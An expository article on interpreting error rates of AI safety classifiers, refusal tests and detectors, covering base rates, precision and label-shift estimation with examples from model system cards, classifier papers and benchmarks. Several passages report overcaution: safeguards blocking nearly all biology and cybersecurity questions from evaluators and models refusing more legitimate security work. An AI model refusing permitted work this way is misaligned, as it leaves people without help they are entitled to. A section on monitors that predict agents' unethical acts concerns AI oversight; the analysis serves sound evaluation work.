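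These results are approximate because the test does not measure exactly the rates used in the formula. A model can respond harmlessly without refusing, for instance by answering only the safe part of a question, so 99.78% probably overstates how often it refuses, which makes the calculated precision too high. The benign prompts come from sensitive areas such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity, where a model is more likely to refuse than in ordinary conversation. For general traffic, this makes the calculated precision too low, perhaps by a lot.

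Readers also need the number of prompts to tell how uncertain a reported percentage is. A refusal rate of 0.23% could be 23 refusals in 10,000 benign prompts, which leaves the odds uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, or six refusals in 2,600, which leaves them uncertain by a factor of 2.2.

Overall rates also depend on the mix of topics in the test. *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Since earlier cards, Anthropic had added a test category for illegal and controlled substances, split one category and merged two others. Because an overall rate is an average across categories, such changes can move it even if the model behaves the same within each category.

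Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions the same category. That model had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. A company whose users never ask about drugs would see a smaller difference. With rates for each category, the company could re-weight the harmful requests to its own mix of topics, then re-weight harmful requests against benign ones.

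Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that carries out tasks with tools. Of the models compared, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. The June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports the opposite change on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Both results look like the effect of moving a threshold. Rankings show the direction of the trade-off, but whether it is worthwhile at a given base rate depends on how much each error rate changed.

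Anthropic ran those agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards that it uses in production, so re-weighting the results predicts the behaviour of the bare model, while most users get the model with its safeguards. Safeguards can make a large difference. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share an underlying model, and Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards that make it suitable for general release. Instructions also affect behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the site's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A company that builds on the model with different instructions would need error rates measured with those instructions.

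OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra likewise covers both harmful and legitimate requests. Google's late-2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A change in percentage points shows whether the newer model is better, but readers can't re-weight it without the older model's rate.

### Refusal rates on live traffic

Developers sometimes publish how often the classifiers that screen a model's traffic intervene in real use. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a new version, measured on live traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system makes decisions that do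 not take effect.

Cunningham and colleagues call this figure a refusal rate in some places and a flag rate in others, and they describe the improvement as a lower false-positive rate. These are different quantities. A flag rate includes the harmful exchanges that the system rightly stops:

flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

The flag rate is a weighted average of the false-positive rate and sensitivity, so it lies between them. If a classifier flags harmful exchanges more often than benign ones, a flag rate of 0.05% means that its false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, whatever the base rate. This is a useful upper bound. The same reasoning shows only that sensitivity is at least 0.05%, which is too low a bound to be useful.

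Four invented cases show how much the flag rate leaves open. In each, the classifier flags 50 of 100,000 exchanges:

| Harmful exchanges | Caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49 | 100% | 0.049% | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 41 | 90% | 0.041% | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 0.005% | 90% |
| 50 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 0.045% | 10% |

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% removed about 330 flags per 100,000 exchanges. If no more than 10 in 100,000 were harmful in either period, false alarms fell by at least 320, so ordinary users benefited. But we can't tell from the flag rates whether the new classifier misses more harmful exchanges, because the rates would be the same if the old one had caught all ten and the new one had caught none. Cunningham and colleagues looked for misses separately, with more than 1,700 hours of human testing, and reported the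 number of serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries. This number helps to compare versions of the system, but it can't replace sensitivity in the formula because it isn't the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches.

A flag does not always lead to a refusal either. In one of their designs, a low-compute first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. An outsider who treated the first classifier's flag rate as the refusal rate would overestimate refusals by a factor of a hundred or more.

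The unit of counting can mislead in the same way. In its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, though it is a hundred times larger, because a session can contain many exchanges and the Fable safeguards cover more topics, including cybersecurity. If a session had 20 exchanges and each had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a safeguard, about 4.9% of sessions would be affected.

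An average over all sessions also hides large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators testing the model met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and on about 35% of the tasks in another test. A biologist would have learned little from the 5% figure. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Evaluators who did not check that log could publish a score that mixed two models' answers under one name.

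*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch to reduce false positives. If the new safeguards still block everything the old ones rightly blocked, those rightful blocks all fit within the remaining 15% or so, and the old precision (the share of blocks that were correct) was at most about 15%. If the old precision was higher, the new safeguards must miss some requests that the old ones rightly caught. This reasoning assumes that the traffic and the standard for what deserves blocking stayed the same. Anthropic still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, but if it now counts some other biology requests as acceptable, the true classes have changed along with the error rates.

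### Detector papers and their test mixes

Academic papers on detectors generally report more of what the calculation needs, but their precision figures are hard to compare because the share of attacks in their test sets varies so much. In the eleven agent-detector evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, it ranged from 16.5% to 86.3%. The example detector from earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 18, would have a precision of 0.78 on the test set with the smallest share of attacks and 0.99 on the one with the largest.

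Readers could still re-weight most of these papers' results with a few lines of arithmetic. According to the audit's list of metrics, four papers give a false-positive rate along with recall or the miss rate. Another five give precision and recall on test sets whose class shares are known, so a reader can calculate the false-positive rate. A tenth, on a system called Praetor, scores attacks and benign tasks separately, but its benign figure counts failed tasks, not false alarms. The eleventh gives no numbers. Abbasi and colleagues found the eleven works through targeted searches up to September 2026 and may have missed others.

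Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, did take that step. Their benchmark tests tools that check whether the references in a scientific paper are real. It has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are valid and the rest contain one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented identifier or a title with a word changed. The researchers chose the detection rate (sensitivity) and false-positive rate as their main measures, and then calculated precision for several base rates. These are some of the results for language models working without search tools:

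| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 on the benchmark | Precision at 2% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.627 | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.890 | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.766 | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 2.6% | 6.4% |

If 2% of references are false, 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 in the table but the highest precision, because it flags so few valid references. It misses more than half of the false references, so a conference with plenty of reviewers to check flagged references might prefer Claude Opus 4.7.

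The 2% base rate may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit that found invented citations in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted at a large machine learning conference in 2025. Because a paper has dozens of references, the share of references that are false would be far lower. At a base rate of 0.1%, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would be below 1%. Kim and colleagues give both error rates, so anyone who doubts the 2% figure can do this calculation.

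HALLMARK also shows how the scoring of some tools' "uncertain" answers can change the rates. The researchers' own checker, bibtex-updater, left about 14% of entries undecided. If those entries count as valid, its detection rate is 0.820 and its false-positive rate is 0.051, for a precision of about 25% at a 2% base rate. If they count as flagged, the rates are 0.987 and 0.140, and precision falls to about 13%. HALLMARK treats this checker's results as an upper bound because the researchers developed it together with the benchmark. For every tool, HALLMARK reports the share of entries it decided.

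They also publish detection rates for each kind of error. GPT-5.1 caught every entry with a non-existent venue or placeholder authors, but did much worse on swapped authors and slightly altered titles. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of each kind, but real bibliographies may not. A conference that knows how common each error is among its submissions can weight the rates to match. It can also leave out errors it would not call hallucinations, such as a real paper cited with the wrong venue. A different tool ranks first under one stricter definition of hallucination.

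A published rate can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same, so the measurement date is part of the result. Kim and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.072 for Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 0.154 in September, through the same third-party service. If the model's detection rate did not change, its precision at a 2% base rate fell from about 20% to 11%.

*PreAct-Bench* tests whether models can foresee an agent's unethical act, and reports miss rates and precision at a single base rate of 8%. The paper took that figure from the share of malicious queries in chatbot logs, as a stand-in for the unknown share of agents that misbehave. Readers can convert the results to other base rates. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model, missed 26.8% of the unethical cases and had a precision of 0.892. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.8%, so at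 a 1% base rate the model's precision would be about 0.49.

GPT-5.4 has a precision of 1.000 in the same table, so it presumably flagged none of the ethical cases. If that figure comes from all 500 ethical cases in the 1,000-case benchmark, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 0.6%. GPT-5.4 caught 69.2% of the unethical cases, so with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, its precision would be 0.91 at the 8% base rate and 0.54 at 1%. Including the raw counts in the table would have made this uncertainty visible.

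The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of unethical cases and has a precision of at least 70%. No model passed, though Gemma3-27B failed only on precision, which was 34.9%. Precision depends on the chosen base rate, so with the same error rates, Gemma3-27B would pass in a population where more than about 27% of cases were unethical.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* proposes that tests of defences against deepfake fraud should report precision over a plausible range of base rates. The hypothetical defence described earlier has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to 8.3% at a base rate of 0.1% and to 0.9% at 0.01%.

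The proposal adds two points that apply to detectors in general. Test designers often choose benign cases that resemble attacks, such as a real executive making an urgent request for money. A defence will disturb a larger share of these than of ordinary calls, so the false-positive rate needs adjusting to the benign calls it will handle in use. An operator can also raise the base rate by choosing which calls to check. Fraud is presumably more common in calls about large transfers, so checking only those gives higher precision than checking every call, if the error rates are the same.

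### A "hallucination rate" with a different denominator for each model

Some published rates look class-conditional but need more careful interpretation. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, allows models to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

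Sensitivity and specificity compare systems on the same positive and negative cases. Here each model's own failures decide which questions count. Take two invented models and 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200/400 = 50% | 200/800 = 25% |
| B | 200 | 320 | 480 | 320/800 = 40% | 320/520 = 62% |

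Model B has the better hallucination rate, yet it gives 120 more wrong answers, and most of the answers it gives are wrong. The rate measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. That is worth measuring, but a user also needs to know how often the model does not know. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on the test but ranked only 15th on the share of failures without a wrong answer. The rate for a model that knows more is also calculated over harder questions, so two models' rates are based on different questions as well as different numbers of questions.

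Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by one minus its accuracy gives the share of all questions it gets wrong, which is 20% for A and 32% for B. The same formula estimates that share for easier or harder questions, if the model's tendency to guess stays the same. The base rate here is the share of questions the model cannot answer, which differs between models even when they serve the same users.

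### Face recognition and medical tests

Two older fields routinely report both error rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) continually tests face recognition software that vendors submit. For software that checks whether two photos show the same person, NIST reports the false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the software accepts, and the false non-match rate, which is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. NIST sets each product's threshold to produce the same stated false match rate and then compares the false non-match rates, so buyers can see how often each product rejects true matches at that setting.

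NIST can publish error rates without guessing how many impostors a customer will face, because the customer can supply that number. Suppose an airport's gates have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 1%, and one traveller in 10,000 uses someone else's passport. Out of a million travellers, the gates would stop nearly all of the 100 impostors and about 10,000 honest people. Only about 1% of the people stopped would be impostors, so the airport would need staff who expect most of the people stopped to be honest.

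Medical journals rely on reporting rules such as the STARD checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. The checklist includes a table of test results against true disease status, with intervals for the accuracy estimates. The table gives readers the counts as well as the rates, so they can do every calculation described so far. STARD-AI (2025) extends the checklist to tests that use AI. STARD also includes how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, and which other conditions the remaining patients had. Similarly, an evaluation of a safety filter would describe how blatant the harmful prompts were and how suspicious the benign ones looked, which would help readers judge whether the test cases resemble their own.

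## Where does the deployment base rate come from?

Re-weighting requires the base rate in the new population. The evaluation cannot supply it because developers choose the mix of cases in their test sets. The best source is a random sample of deployment cases that people have labelled. The next best is statistics from a similar population, followed by an estimate from the system's own flags and, as a last resort, an assumed range. Operators can label a sample of their own traffic, but outsiders usually have to rely on one of the weaker sources.

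### Labelling a random sample of live cases

Suppose the operator of the example detector draws 10,000 live prompts at random, and reviewers find that 120 of them are harmful. The estimated base rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 1.4%. This estimate doesn't use the detector's outputs, so the detector's error rates cannot distort it. However, reviewers must label many prompts when harms are rare.

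Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest reduces that work. Every day, Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. It samples more heavily from items with many views and high scores from a risk model, then corrects for the over-sampling by weighting each item by one over its chance of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk model raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. A poor risk model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers degraded the risk scores in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while its interval widened by up to 63%.

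Pinterest measures its base rate per view, so one violating image with a million views counts for more than a thousand that almost nobody saw. A per-view base rate should be paired with per-view error rates, and Pinterest also weights its labeller's error rates by views.

Labels collected in other ways are a poor substitute for a random sample. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violations and confirmed user reports. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives a medical example in which people in high-income areas find it easier to attend appointments and so are more likely to have a label. It corrects for this by estimating each person's chance of having a label from known characteristics, which helps only if those characteristics explain who gets one.

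Outsiders cannot borrow Pinterest's figures, because the company keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

### Statistics from a similar population

Two of the earlier base rates were borrowed, and both counted a different unit from the one the system classifies. *PreAct-Bench* relied on a count of chatbot queries rather than agents, and the audit that Kim and colleagues cite counted papers rather than references. A borrowed base rate is reliable only to the extent that its unit, definition of a positive case and population match those of the deployment.

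If the populations differ in measured ways, standardisation can correct for part of the mismatch. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021) applies it to surveys of COVID-19 antibodies. Among the routine-care patients in one survey at a New York hospital, 67% were women and 4% were under 20, compared with 52% and 23% of the city. The researchers calculated the share of positive tests within each sex, age and race group, then averaged those shares, weighted by the city's census proportions. In one round of the survey, this moved the estimate by as much as nine percentage points.

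The same approach could work for AI traffic. If 1.4% of general chat prompts and 0.2% of coding prompts are harmful, a company with 90% coding traffic would expect a base rate of 0.32%. This assumes its coding users resemble those in the original data.

### Working back from the flag rate

An operator can count flags without labelling anything. The flag rate is an average of the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, weighted by the share of each class, so it can be written as

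flag rate = false-positive rate + π × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The bracket equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is called Youden's J. Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the authors of *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

π = (flag rate − false-positive rate)/J

For the example detector, J is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85. If it flags 6% of live prompts, π is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 prompts, it flags 600, but would flag only 500 if all were benign. Replacing a benign prompt with a harmful one adds 0.85 of a flag on average, so the extra 100 flags imply about 118 harmful prompts.

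If the detector flags only 4% of prompts, the formula gives a prevalence of −1.2%, because the detector has flagged fewer prompts than its published false-positive rate predicts for entirely benign traffic. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for this estimator, warns that results below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

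The published rates may not apply to the new traffic, or the test sample may be too small to estimate them precisely. The interval for the example detector's false-positive rate runs from 3.4% to 7.3%, so a flag rate of 4% is compatible with a true false-positive rate of 3.9% and very few harmful prompts. Sampling error would be unlikely to explain a flag rate as low as 2%.

Rosin and colleagues ran into this problem in North Carolina, where 24 of 2,973 patients (0.81%) tested positive for antibodies. The test's false-positive rate, measured on 277 blood samples from before the pandemic, was higher, at 1.08%, so the corrected estimate was negative. As is usual, they set it to zero, and they gave an interval from 0% to 1.00%. Setting negative estimates to zero can make such intervals unreliable. In one of their simulations, with a true base rate of 1%, only 59% of the nominal 95% intervals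 contained the true value, because the method had set 39% of the estimates to zero and given them intervals that were too narrow.

### How precise is the estimate?

The estimate inherits sampling error from the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the flag rate. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative test cases, m live cases, false-positive rate f and flag rate φ, its variance is approximately

[π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + (1 − π)² × f × (1 − f)/n₀ + φ × (1 − φ)/m] / J²

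Suppose the 6% flag rate comes from 10,000 live prompts. The estimated base rate then has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, as large as the estimate, and a 95% interval from zero to 3.5%. Labelling the same 10,000 prompts gave an interval of 1.0% to 1.4%.

About 94% of the variance comes from the 500 benign test prompts, because nearly all live prompts are benign and any error in the estimated false-positive rate applies to every benign prompt. Counting flags on more live traffic would barely narrow the interval. Narrowing it to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 9,900 benign test prompts, even with unlimited live traffic.

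When the base rate rises by one percentage point, the flag rate rises by only J points. Estimating the base rate from the flag rate therefore divides every error by J, and the variance by J². With the same errors in the measured rates, a detector with a J of 0.2 would give an estimate with 18 times the variance of the example detector's. At a J of zero, the system flags both classes equally often, so its flags carry no information about the base rate. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, recommends resampling all the data sets together to get an interval, and notes that a weak classifier can make that interval too wide to be useful.

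*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the estimator on a much larger set of unlabelled cases. The researchers wanted to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were truly similar, and they used GPT-5.4 to judge the pairs. They measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, where it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. They then resampled papers and error rates 10,000 times to calculate intervals.

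The false-positive rate is estimated from only three false matches, so it could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. This limits what we can learn from the 65,704 pairs. If the model called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected estimate would be 8%, but the true share could be as low as 1% or as high as 10%.

Changes in the base rate are easier to estimate than its level. *Beyond survivorship bias* shows that when a classifier has the same error rates in two populations, the false-positive rate cancels out of the difference:

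change in π = change in flag rate / J

If the example detector's flag rate rises from 6% to 7%, the base rate has risen by about 1.2 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts in each period, the margin of error is 0.8 points for this change and 2.3 points for the base rate itself. An operator can therefore tell that harmful traffic is rising without knowing precisely how much there is.

### Several classes at once

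A system with more than two classes needs one equation for each decision. The three-class content filter from earlier gives these equations for the shares of prompts that it labels as self-harm and violence:

self-harm decisions = 0.03 × benign + 0.85 × self-harm + 0.10 × violence

violence decisions = 0.01 × benign + 0.05 × self-harm + 0.80 × violence

The three true shares also add up to one. If the filter labels 3.96% of live prompts as self-harm and 2.62% as violence, the solution is 97% benign, 1% self-harm and 2% violence. If it labels only 3.5% as self-harm, the estimated share of self-harm prompts falls from 1% to 0.44%, so a small error in one count can greatly change the estimate for a rare class.

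The equations are solved by inverting the confusion matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this method black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the system's decisions. Epidemiologists had already used a version of it in 1966. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as label shift holds, every class in the new population appears in the test data, and the matrix has an inverse. It therefore can't be used if new kinds of harm have appeared since the test.

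With two classes, the determinant of the matrix of error rates is J. With more classes, the matrix has no inverse if the system cannot tell some of them apart. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the matrix gets closer to having no inverse. The bound has a squared term in its denominator, like the J² above.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, improve the intervals. They put an interval around every entry in the matrix and every decision share, and keep all the base rates compatible with them. A reader can try the idea by hand on two classes. The example detector's intervals are 0.871 to 0.923 for sensitivity, 0.034 to 0.073 for the false-positive rate and 0.056 to 0.065 for the flag rate. The highest base rate compatible with these intervals is 3.7% and the lowest is zero, close to the range from the variance formula.

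These intervals also assume label shift. Li and colleagues tested their method on driving images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. They used it to build sets of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. Even with the true class shares for Boston, the ordinary method fell short of 90%, probably because the objects looked different there. The new intervals kept coverage above 90%, but only because their extra width offset some of the mismatch, and that extra width shrinks as the sample grows. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that researchers have tested most methods of estimating class shares under label shift and paid much less attention to other kinds of change.

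### Using the scores as well as the flags

Matrix inversion treats a prompt that barely crossed the threshold the same as one with a score near 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves, through a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with the base rate of the data behind the scores.
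2. Adjust every live case's score to the current base rate, using the odds formula.
3. Average the adjusted scores to get a new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

Suppose the example detector gives flagged prompts a score of 0.947 and all others 0.095, the share of harmful prompts in each group of the balanced test set. If it flags 6% of live prompts, the average score across all live prompts is 14.6% in the first round. The next three rounds give 6.2%, 3.9% and 2.9%, and the procedure settles at 1.2%, which matches the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

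Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain this agreement in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* by showing that matrix inversion is roughly equivalent to expectation-maximisation with scores this coarse. Finer scores contain more information, and using them in the paper's experiments cut the mean squared error by a factor of 2 to 10, depending on the size of the shift.

The scores have to be calibrated, which means that 90% of the test cases with a score of 0.9 are positive. If the two-score detector were overconfident and gave scores of 0.98 and 0.02, the procedure would settle at 4.2% instead of 1.2%. Neural networks are often miscalibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that a common remedy called temperature scaling still leaves the average score for a class different from its true share. Expectation-maximisation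 did better than matrix inversion with an extra correction for each class, but worse without calibration.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data. When the true base rate was 10%, expectation-maximisation gave an estimate of 14.7% and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. They had estimated the matrix on the network's own training data, which probably understated the network's error rates on new cases.

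*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* relaxes the calibration requirement. Its method counts the predicted classes of the cases that the system is most confident about, then goes through the rest in order of confidence, adjusting each score to the running count. The top class must be correct after each adjustment, but its probability need not be exact. The method beat expectation-maximisation on two standard image datasets. It may suit rare harms less well because it relies on confident decisions, and a high score from a balanced test can be misleading when harm is rare.

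Outsiders seldom have scores for live cases, so these methods are mostly useful to operators. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, however, requires only a flag rate and two published error rates.

### A quality gate that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate, which works alongside an LLM judge, passes or fails each conversation. They compared the gate's decisions with a full human review of the transcripts. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, and its pooled catch rate across batches was about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

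When a gate flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the defect rate is zero or negative, whatever the gate's error rates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a gate cannot even put an upper limit on the true defect rate, but it can if its sensitivity is known. If the gate caught 20% of defective conversations and raised no false alarms, zero flags in 100 conversations would put the flag rate below about 3% and the defect rate below about 15%.

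But this gate's sensitivity to most quality problems was probably close to zero. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The LLM judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never used the judge's assessments. If the sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both zero, J is also zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

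Even when a gate flags some conversations, the defect rate estimated from its flags can be wrong. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, this gate failed 121 (32%), all for a missing response. Dividing that rate by a sensitivity of 0.2 gives a defect rate of 159%, which is impossible.

Zhang and colleagues also work through a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of conversations. If its sensitivity is between 0.18 and 0.22 and its specificity is between 0.95 and 1, the true defect rate would be between 29% and 56%. This is only a rough illustration, because they never measured specificity and they calculated sensitivity over recurring problems, not individual conversations. The test conversations also came from a generator that over-sampled difficult situations. Researchers use the same correction when LLM judges grade other models, and the result depends just as heavily on the judge's error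 rates.

### Rare violations and false positives

Pinterest's daily sample also needs this correction at times, because a language model does the labelling. Dobi and colleagues work out how far the measured share of violations is from the true one. As a fraction of the true base rate, the error is approximately

false-positive rate/π − (1 − sensitivity)

If 1,000 of a million views go to violating content, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 900 of them and wrongly flags 999 others. The measured share is 0.19% instead of 0.1%, or 90% too high. If only 100 of the views were violations, the measured share would be almost eleven times the true share. Missed violations matter less, because they can lower the measured share by at most the true share. If sensitivity fell to 0.50, the measured share in the first example would still be 50% too high.

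Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions to reduce false positives while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. It treats a sudden rise in measured violations as suspect until someone has checked the most influential cases. Human reviewers typically find that the false positives are borderline content, so a rise in them may still indicate a worse experience for users.

Pinterest applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's disagreement with human reviewers is large enough to look like a real trend. Otherwise, the correction removes little bias and adds the uncertainty of another estimated rate. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100,000 checked benign items. Pinterest's error rates describe current content because they come from human checks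 on a random part of the same daily sample. An outsider using published error rates has to assume that they still apply.

### Using the same error rates twice

An outsider who only has flags to work from uses the published error rates to estimate the base rate π, then uses them again to predict performance. A mistake in either rate therefore affects both steps.

Suppose 2% of live prompts are harmful, and a reader relies on the example detector's published sensitivity of 0.90 and false-positive rate of 0.05. One of those rates is wrong for the live traffic:

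| Actual rate in deployment | Flag rate | Estimated base rate (true value 2%) | Estimated precision | True precision | Estimated misses per 10,000 | True misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate is 0.04 | 5.7% | 0.8% | 13% | 31% | 8 | 20 |
| Sensitivity is 0.60 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 19% | 20% | 13 | 80 |

In the first row, a reader who had the wrong false-positive rate but knew the true base rate would have predicted a precision of 27%, fairly close to the real 31%. Estimating the base rate from that same false-positive rate lowers the prediction to 13%.

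A wrong sensitivity, by contrast, leaves the precision estimate about right, because subtracting the expected false alarms from the total flags still gives a good estimate of the true alerts. But the reader underestimates the base rate by a third and the number of missed harmful prompts by a factor of six. The live flag rate can't reveal the error in either row, because the reader calculates π to match it.

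### When only a range is available

A reader without a usable flag rate or outside statistic can calculate performance over a range of base rates. If the example detector's base rate is between 0.5% and 2%, its precision is between 8% and 27%.

A flag rate sets an upper limit on the base rate π even when the false-positive rate is uncertain. True alerts cannot outnumber all alerts, so π is at most the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. For a flag rate of 6% and a sensitivity of 0.90, that limit is 6.7%.

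A rough bound on the base rate is enough for some decisions. Half of the example detector's alerts are true at a base rate of 5.3%, so a buyer who is confident that the base rate is below 2% can conclude that most alerts will be false, as long as the published error rates hold.

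## What does the label-shift assumption say, and when is it reasonable?

The usual justification for re-weighting is label shift, an assumption about the inputs the system receives, such as prompts, images or answers. Re-weighting needs only a weaker version of this assumption, and even that is more plausible for some evaluations than others.

### The exact assumption and its weaker form

Label shift requires for every true class that

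P(input | true class) in the test set = P(input | true class) in deployment

*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) states the label-shift assumption for every possible set of inputs, which makes it demanding. If 20% of the harmful test prompts are about weapons, then 20% of the harmful live prompts must be too. The same goes for prompts in French, prompts longer than a page and any other group someone could define.

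The re-weighting formulas use only the system's error rates, so they need only

P(output | true class) in the test set = P(output | true class) in deployment

Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift implies this weaker condition. A fixed detector's output depends on the true class only through the input, so if harmful prompts have the same distribution as before, the detector's sensitivity, the share of harmful prompts it flags, also stays the same.

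Sensitivity can stay the same even when label shift is false. Suppose half the harmful test prompts are direct requests, half are disguised as fiction, and the detector catches 90% of each kind. If live users disguise 80% of their harmful prompts as fiction, label shift is false, but sensitivity is still 90%.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call the weaker condition "weak prior shift" and present a way to test it. Unlabelled live traffic can sometimes show that it fails. Suppose a detector gives medium scores to 12% of benign test prompts and 20% of harmful ones. If those rates hold on live traffic, between 12% and 20% of live prompts will get medium scores, whatever the base rate. A share of 30% would therefore rule the condition out, but a share of 14% would not confirm it, because a new kind of harmful prompt that gets the same scores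 as benign prompts would affect the scores in the same way as a lower base rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes the weaker condition, that a judge's verdicts, given the true label, follow the same distribution in the labelled calibration data and in the test data. Its reason is that researchers normally use the same judge and prompt for both. That reason is weak, because using the same judge only fixes how it responds to a particular answer, while its error rate on correct answers also depends on which correct answers it is given.

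### The 2005 exchange over cause and effect

The journal *Machine Learning* published a dispute about this assumption in 2005. Researchers had been recommending ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, partly because the curves should stay the same when the base rate changes. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argued that it is unreasonable to expect this when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the inputs cause the class.

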